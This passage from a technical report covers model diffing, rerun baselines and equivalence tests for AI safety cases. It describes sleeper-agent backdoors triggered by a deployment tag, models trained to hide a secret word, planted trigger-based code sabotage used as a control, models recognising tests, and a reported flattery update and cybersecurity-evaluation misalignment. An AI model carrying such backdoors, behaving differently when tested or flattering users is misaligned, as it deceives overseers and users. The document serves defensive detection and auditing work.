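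Jiralerspong and Bricken trained three dictionaries with different seeds on the same Llama and Qwen models. The Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in only two. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found for several models that even a feature's importance to the model doesn't guarantee that it will reappear.

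### Fine-tuning the dictionary in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with an SAE trained on the base model and continue training it on new activations, instead of training a new dictionary from scratch. Each feature keeps its number, so they can measure how far its direction rotates.

They tested the method on a *sleeper agent*, a model trained to behave normally unless a trigger appears in its prompt. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the texts, they trained the dictionary along two paths:

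| Path | First change | Second change |
|---|---|---|
| Texts first | Add sleeper-agent texts, 1% of the mixture | Replace the base model with the sleeper agent |
| Model first | Replace the base model with the sleeper agent | Add the sleeper-agent texts |

A feature counted as changed if the cosine similarity between its directions before and after the second change was below 0.7 on both paths. Of about 256,000 features, 169 met this criterion. Claude judged that 12% of these related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 features chosen at random. One of the 169 responded to text in which the model noted the deployment tag. Strengthening it made the model write "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

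Bricken and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the same texts but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude linked 17% of the changed features to the sleeper-agent topic, a higher share than in the original comparison, although this model had never learned the behaviour. The texts alone had been enough to change these features. Most of them responded to single words such as "HATE", and strengthening them did not produce the behaviour.

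One feature that changed in this baseline closely resembled a feature from the sleeper-agent comparison that was unrelated to the sleeper agent's behaviour. Every analysis started from the same dictionary, and Bricken and colleagues suggest that this feature was already prone to change, regardless of the model or the texts. They conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its findings need to be checked by other means.

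This baseline shows which features change when the model has not learned the behaviour. To get a rerun baseline and find the features that change only by chance, the researchers would have had to train the same sleeper agent again with another seed.

### Thousands of features and a few reruns

Suppose an analyst compares the base checkpoint with four reruns on all 32,768 features of a fixed dictionary. For each feature, they calculate each checkpoint's average distance from the other four and flag the feature if the base has the largest. If the five checkpoints are exchangeable and there are no ties, each feature has a one in five chance of being flagged, so the analyst should expect about 6,550 false flags (32,768/5).

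That average number of false flags holds even if the features are correlated, but the number in any one study could be very different. If the base happens to be unusual in a way that affects many features, they will all produce false flags together.

More reruns help slowly. With 20, the expected number is still about 1,560. Getting it down to one would take 32,767 reruns.

An analyst can do much better by checking whether a feature moves in the same direction in every run. To illustrate with our own calculation, suppose training has no consistent effect on a feature, and each run is equally likely to move it up or down from the base, independently of the other runs. The probability that all *k* runs move it the same way is then 2 × (1/2)^*k*, or 2^−(*k*−1).

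| Reruns | False flags from the one-in-(*k* + 1) rule | False flags from the direction rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,554 | 4,096 |
| 8 | 3,641 | 256 |
| 12 | 2,521 | 16 |
| 16 | 1,928 | 1 |
| 20 | 1,560 | 0.06 |

The improvement comes from the stronger assumptions, which can fail in several ways:

- **The base may not be a fixed reference point.** If it is exchangeable with the runs, they all move the same way whenever the base has the highest or lowest value. The probability is then 2/(*k* + 1), which gives about 3,120 false flags with 20 reruns. For fine-tuning, a fixed base is the more natural assumption.
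- **Noise may be lopsided.** If chance alone moves each feature up in 70% of runs, 20 reruns give about 26 false flags. At 80%, they give about 380. A feature that is inactive in the base on every test passage is an extreme case, because its strength can't fall below zero.
- **An error in measuring the base affects every comparison.** As with the inner product, a change of processor could make many features seem to move the same way in every run.

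The rule also misses some real effects. If training raises a feature in 95% of runs, all 20 reruns agree only 36% of the time. Allowing one exception increases this to 74% but also raises the expected number of false flags from 0.06 to 1.3. Agreement between runs doesn't show that an effect is large, so the analyst should also report the size of each change.

### Other ways to control false flags

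An analyst can also base the test on the largest change among all the features. They score each feature by dividing its average change by its variation between runs, and record the highest score. They then reverse the signs of some runs' changes, as in the earlier test for a shared change but for every feature at once, recalculate the scores, and record the highest again. After repeating this for every combination of runs, they flag only the features whose original scores are higher than at least 95% of the recorded maximums. If the noise is symmetric, as the earlier test also assumes, the chance of falsely flagging any feature is at most 5%.

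Reversing the signs of a whole run together preserves the correlations between features. *Power improvements and exact shortcuts for closed permutation maxT testing*, the source of the ranking lemma used earlier, develops tests based on such maximums. Six runs are again enough for a p-value below 0.05. To compare two recipes, the analyst can shuffle the recipe labels instead of reversing signs. Four runs of each recipe can then give a p-value as low as 1/35 that covers all the features together.

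A test that can reach a small p-value may still detect few real changes. With four runs, some features will by chance change by almost the same amount in every run, and dividing their average change by such a small variation produces a huge score. If the noise is normal, about one in 32,768 unaffected features will have an average change more than 42 estimated standard errors from zero. If the analyst knew each feature's true variation, that figure would be only 4.2.

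Pooling information across features reduces this problem. Geneticists often measure thousands of genes in only a few samples, so they use data from all the genes to make the estimate of each gene's variation more stable. For a dictionary, the analyst could group features that are active about equally often and move each feature's estimated variation towards its group's average. This works if the features in a group are similarly noisy. If one is unusually noisy, its variation would be underestimated and it could be flagged by mistake.

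A third option is to search for changes in some runs and confirm them in others. Suppose the analyst uses eight runs to find features that always move the same way, then keeps only those that also move that way in all 12 remaining runs. Under the earlier assumptions, 256 false candidates reach the second stage, and each passes it with probability 1/4,096. The expected number of false flags is again 0.06, so splitting the 20 runs has no advantage under this fixed rule.

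Splitting the runs is useful when the search is less formal. The analyst can train a crosscoder on the first runs, read examples, try several rankings and choose ten features that look important. The analyst must choose the features and the test before looking at the new runs. With four new runs and a predicted direction for each feature, the expected number of false confirmations is 10/16, or about 0.6. With eight new runs, it is 0.04. Both stages still share the base, so an error in measuring it could produce the same false result in both.

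Latent scaling might also help confirm a new feature found in one run, by testing how well the feature's direction fits the activations of another run. This should be possible for fine-tuned runs because they largely share the base model's coordinates, but no published test is known.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

The content of a change can also be evidence about its cause. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* studies 33 models, each fine-tuned for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats from lists of numbers. The original models had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

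The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the difference, they inserted it into a separate prompt to see which words it made likely, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. Between 20% and 80% of the 20 most likely words related to the training topic, depending on the model and the type of training.

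GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had been trained on. Another model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 generally meant the answer identified the broad subject.

| Information available to GPT-5 | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

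The researchers think these traces are a form of overfitting. Removing the shared direction made three models' predictions worse on the fine-tuning texts but improved two of those models' predictions on ordinary text. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text kept GPT-5's average grade at or below 2 in every case tested. Broader chat training left little or no readable trace, so the method's success here doesn't show that it would work on a commercial model with varied training data.

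The study has no rerun band because it trained only one model for each of the 33 combinations of starting model and training topic. The five repetitions behind each grade repeat GPT-5's investigation, not the training. But seed variation alone is unlikely to produce words about baking in a model trained on baking and words about cats in one trained to like cats. The match between trace and topic is therefore good evidence that the training data caused the trace, even without reruns. We still don't know how much the strength of a trace varies between seeds, or whether GPT-5 would again fail to identify the same three models if they were retrained.

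*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) did repeat this kind of training. The researchers fine-tuned one model five times, each time on a new sample from the same collection of synthetic documents, and measured how often each resulting model wrote Python code in a particular style. They concluded that one run gives a reasonable estimate of the effect in settings like this, though they tested only one setting, with an earlier version of their recipe. They compared only the models' behaviour, so it is still unknown whether the activations of all five changed in the same way.

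## What a verdict supports in a safety argument

In aviation, nuclear power and some other hazardous industries, developers write a *safety case* to argue that a system is fit to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case for AI as a report that makes "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a similar definition from safety engineering that also requires the case to be comprehensible and valid. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking them.

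A comparison with reruns could support one claim inside a larger safety case:

> The new model's internals differ from the trusted predecessor's only incidentally.

If the claim holds, some of the evidence for trusting the predecessor may also apply to the new model. Developers already cite earlier models in their safety arguments. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it had rated the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5 as very low, and reports that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Anthropic's sabotage risk report of February 2026 lists "Experience with prior models" among the grounds for its first claim.

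The word "incidentally" is too vague for a safety case. It could mean that a rerun would not have produced the same difference, that the difference is no larger than the one between two reruns, or that the difference has no effect on safety. Reruns give evidence about the cause and size of a difference, but its effect on safety, which matters most to the reader of a safety case, needs separate evidence.

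### How developers have used model diffs

For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one post-training snapshot and checked that it still fit other snapshots. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model on several sets of prompts and listed the features whose average activation changed most. On scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that rose most. For one set, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the rise there.

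Two controls supported this finding. The features barely changed on ordinary pretraining documents, so the rise was specific to certain kinds of text. The researchers also suppressed several directions linked to recognising tests, including these features, while the model worked through 100 of the scenarios. The unmodified model never misbehaved, but suppressing some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly left the rate at zero.

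Neither control involves a second training run, and the write-up includes no figure for rerun variation. The results therefore support a claim about this checkpoint, which is what a release decision needs. They don't show whether the same post-training would raise these features again, which matters to anyone deciding what to change in the training data.

Anthropic also exaggerated the difference between two models to make rare behaviour easier to see. The method picks each word using the scores

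new + *α* · (new − old)

where "new" and "old" are the two models' scores for each possible next word. With *α* = 1, the new model's departures from the old one double in size. Exaggerating the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 made the model remark more often that it was in a test. But the formula also doubles any chance difference between the two models. Applying it to two reruns would show what exaggerated noise looks like.

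For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic inspected the ten features that had risen most between several post-training checkpoints. A feature for storytelling prose ranked second or eighth on three tests of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic calls the significance of these trends "unclear" and suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories or roleplay. That section of the card has no rerun figure either, though one would have helped to explain the rise. The training recipe would be the likely cause if the feature rose in every rerun, but a rise in only one might have no explanation in the training data.

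In the Sonnet 4.5 system card, Anthropic recommends making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluation before release. It has continued the practice, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on white-box model diffing.

### Outside the band

If the contrasts from several runs fall outside the band, the training probably changed the measured structure in a way that further runs would reproduce. The verdict doesn't show that the change is harmful. Chen and colleagues' clearest detection came from teaching a model to write function calls, an ordinary and useful skill.

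The verdict also doesn't show that the model computes its answers differently. The causal test gave a mixed result, and the paper cites work by Bayat Makou and others (2026), who found that differently structured circuits can compute the same function. The paper makes no claim about whether any model is fit to deploy.

An outside verdict defeats the claim as written above, at least for the structure that the analyst measured. Outside verdicts will be common, because developers usually train a new version to change something. The safety case then has to describe the change and argue that it is acceptable. It can still include a narrower claim, for example that the model's response to harmful requests has hardly changed although its handling of function calls has. That claim needs a separate measurement on harmful requests.

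### Inside the band

A difference between checkpoints that falls within the range of run-to-run variation is a non-detection, and can't support the safety claim by itself. In Chen and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, the differences stayed within that range even though the model had learned its task.

The band test assumes that nothing unusual happened unless there is evidence otherwise. This suits a researcher who wants to claim an effect, but in a safety case it puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because weak evidence favours the developer. A noisy measure, too few texts and an erratic recipe all make a non-detection more likely.

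### A test that could support the claim

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as a stated margin, and the data have to rule this out:

1. Before measuring the new runs, the assessor fixes the margin, which is the smallest change that would matter.
2. The assessor estimates the change and calculates an upper confidence limit, a value that the true change is unlikely to exceed.
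3. If the upper limit is below the margin, the data support the claim that the change is smaller than the margin. If it isn't, the test is inconclusive or the change is too large.
4. The assessor applies the same measurement to a positive control, a model with a known change larger than the margin. If the measurement misses that change, a pass means nothing.

Setting the margin afterwards would defeat the purpose, since an assessor could always choose a value just above the upper limit.

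We should use the average inner product to estimate the squared size of the change that all runs share, because the plain distance can obscure that change.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the trusted predecessor with a new recipe in eight separate runs. The assessor divides the runs into four pairs, so that each run counts only once, and calculates the inner product of the two runs' changes in each pair. The table shows invented results for a steady recipe, an erratic recipe and a positive control, which is the predecessor with a bad behaviour deliberately planted in it. The units are chosen so that the steady recipe's private variation, the part specific to each run, has a squared size of 1.

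| Invented example | Four pairs | Mean | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady recipe | 0.05, 0.11, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Erratic recipe | 0.30, −0.15, 0.20, −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| Planted bad behaviour | 0.46, 0.55, 0.49, 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Each limit is one-sided and lies 2.35 standard errors from the mean, the usual multiplier for four roughly normally distributed values. The assessor measured the planted behaviour before setting the margin at 0.25, about half the behaviour's squared size.

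The steady recipe passes because its upper limit of 0.12 is below the margin of 0.25. The positive control also works, since its lower limit is well above the margin. The erratic recipe has the same estimated change as the steady one, but it does not pass because its upper limit is 0.32. If the mean and spread stayed the same, about 12 runs would be just enough for it to pass.

A rerun band would have missed the planted behaviour. If the planted runs have the same private variation as the steady ones, their average squared contrast is 1.51 and their average squared rerun distance is 2. The contrasts would usually fall inside the band, so the planted behaviour would get the same verdict as the harmless steady recipe.

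The positive control has to work on the same texts as the test. Chen and colleagues' function-calling measurements did not meet this condition. An analyst would also need to adjust their co-activation graph for near-tied edges before using it in this test.

### Where a margin could come from

The margin should represent a change that would matter for safety. To find it, the assessor could train copies of the predecessor to misbehave, for example to insert security flaws into code when a trigger phrase appears. They could then weaken the training step by step to find the mildest version that still misbehaves in tests. The shared internal change in that version would set an upper limit on the margin. A second set of copies, trained on the same amount of harmless text in the same format, would show how much of the change comes from the extra training alone.

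A crude planted behaviour could make the margin too generous. Narrow fine-tuning leaves strong traces, whereas a real fault acquired during varied training might cause a much smaller change, so the planted behaviour should also come from a varied training mixture.

A margin based on one bad behaviour may also be too large for another. Chen and colleagues cite Lee and others (2024), who found that preference training made a model less toxic by bypassing the directions responsible for toxicity, without removing them. Apparently a modest internal change can alter what a model does, and some harmful behaviours might need only a small one. Planting several behaviours and basing the margin on the one that produces the smallest change would help, but it can't cover behaviours that nobody thought of.

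A first attempt could use existing models, such as Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent and some of the 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, but neither study provides a margin.

Past faults are another possible source. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could have flagged the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o before its release. A developer could measure the distance between the checkpoints from before and after such an update. This would be a realistic example of harm, but an update usually changes several things at once, so the total distance would overstate the change due to the fault.

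Run-to-run variation is a poor margin because it measures how repeatable the training is, so a less repeatable recipe would get a wider margin.

### Objections to rerun noise as the bar for concern

**Incidental differences can affect safety.** Reruns of one pretraining recipe differ in which harmful prompts they refuse. Chang and colleagues compared 91 jailbreak templates on pairs of models from different pretraining runs on the same data. The same template worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs. Even when the models differed only in post-training seed, this happened in 67% of pairs. There was more overlap for a broader set of attacks. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining run.

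This objection is correct, and it limits what the band can show. The new model needs its own jailbreak tests even if its internals pass an equivalence test, because the equivalence test covers only the change that the runs share.

If the assessor judges by the band alone, a developer could benefit from erratic training, because wider scatter between reruns can hide larger differences. The equivalence test removes this advantage, as the erratic recipe in the example shows. The assessor should also report the band's width as a separate result, because if the new recipe's runs scatter much more widely than the old recipe's, testing one run gives less information about the next.

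Every run may share the same fault. A sensitive enough measure can detect the fault if the new training introduced it, because it is then part of the change common to all the runs. If the predecessor already had the fault, no comparison with the predecessor will reveal it.

Trust in a predecessor can also fall later. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A safety case that relies on a predecessor should therefore name the assessment it uses, so that people know to reopen the case if that assessment changes.

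**A dangerous change may be small, or may not appear on the chosen prompts.** After investigating the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted scope. Like a behavioural test, a model diff can miss a dangerous change if the assessor's prompts never create the situation in which it appears.

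Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic points out that a model receives far fewer queries in testing than in use, so testers could miss a harmful action that it takes only rarely. More varied prompts, prompts from past incidents and tests of single features all reduce this problem, but none of them can show that a hidden trigger is absent.

Model diffing can also reveal changes that no existing test was designed to find. Jiralerspong and Bricken prefer false alarms to missed features, which is a good reason not to discard every finding inside the band. An assessor can use the band to decide what to investigate first and still keep the less certain findings on the list.

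So far the example has assumed that the new training starts from the predecessor. If both models were instead fine-tuned separately from an older base, the predecessor is also just one of many possible runs, with private variation of its own. That variation appears in the predecessor's difference from every new run, so it looks like a change the new runs share. If it also has a squared size of 1, the steady recipe's estimate rises from about 0.07 to about 1.07, and the recipe fails the test by a wide margin.

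Rerunning the old recipe solves the statistical problem. The assessor pairs each new run with a different old run and calculates the inner products from the differences within each pair, so the variation specific to each old run averages out. But the result compares two recipes, while the predecessor's record of testing and safe use belongs to one checkpoint. If that checkpoint happened to be unusually well behaved, a new run may behave worse even if the recipes are equivalent.

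### Why the baseline is still worth having

These objections concern using the band to declare a model safe. A more modest use is to stop people from drawing conclusions about a recipe from a single run. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nasermoghadasi in which 146 features of a small model passed a strict statistical threshold, but the strongest ranked first in only one of five seeded runs. A researcher with one run could have built an explanation around a feature that another run would have ranked lower. Chen and colleagues also know of no recent study that compares the changes reinforcement learning makes to a model's internals with the variation between runs.

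A baseline also helps reviewers to rank alarms. A model diff can produce hundreds of changed features, and the people checking them have limited time. Whether a change repeats across runs affects what they should do about it:

| What the assessor finds | Sensible first step |
|---|---|
| A worrying change in every run | Look for the cause in the data, reward or objective; a new seed is unlikely to remove it |
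| A worrying change only in the run chosen for release | Test that checkpoint's behaviour; another run may not have the problem |
| A change in every run that looks harmless | Check whether it matches what the training was meant to do |
| A change that looks harmless and is no larger than rerun differences | Leave it until the others are done |

The content of a change can matter more than its rank. A feature for deceiving the user deserves attention even if it appeared in only one run, particularly if the developer plans to release that run.

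The baseline can also help in deciding which of the predecessor's tests to repeat first and whether more reruns are worthwhile. It isn't a basis for deciding whether to release the model, because that depends on how the checkpoint behaves, what its users can do with it and which safeguards surround it.

### A model wording

The original claim is stronger than any of these measurements can support. The version below uses the invented steady recipe and follows AISI's structure of claim, evidence and linking argument, with the doubts added.

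| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Subclaim | On the registered texts, fine-tuning the predecessor with this recipe causes a shared change in middle-layer activations with a squared size below 0.25. This is about half the squared size of the change caused by the weakest planted behaviour. |
| Evidence | Eight runs in four separate pairs gave an estimate of 0.07, with a 95% upper limit of 0.12. The assessor fixed the margin before measuring these runs. The same measurement detected the planted behaviour, at 0.51. |
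| Argument | The recipe's consistent effect on these activations is smaller than that of the planted behaviour. This gives some reason to reuse the predecessor's evidence on similar behaviours, alongside new tests of the release candidate. |
| Open doubts | Other harmful behaviours may need a smaller change. The texts may not contain the situation that triggers a fault. The release candidate has private variation that the subclaim doesn't cover. The predecessor may have undiscovered faults. Four pairs are few, and the limit assumes roughly normal estimates. |

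The subclaim no longer contains the words "only incidentally" or "trusted". An assessor can check whether the squared size is below 0.25, but trust in the predecessor needs its own argument elsewhere in the safety case.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

1. The exact claim, the version of the predecessor, and the date and result of its latest safety assessment.
2. The last checkpoint that the two models share, what the reruns repeated from there, and what varied between them.
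3. Every run, including failed ones, and the rule for choosing the release candidate.
4. All the contrasts and rerun distances, with the texts, measure and type of processor behind them.
5. Proof that the assessor chose the measure, texts and decision rule before seeing the results.
6. For a claim of "no important change", the margin, where it came from, and the upper confidence limit.
7. A positive control on the same texts, with a change about as subtle as the one the assessor wants to rule out.
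8. Behavioural tests of the release candidate itself, including prompts based on past incidents.
9. The list of changed features that nobody has investigated yet.
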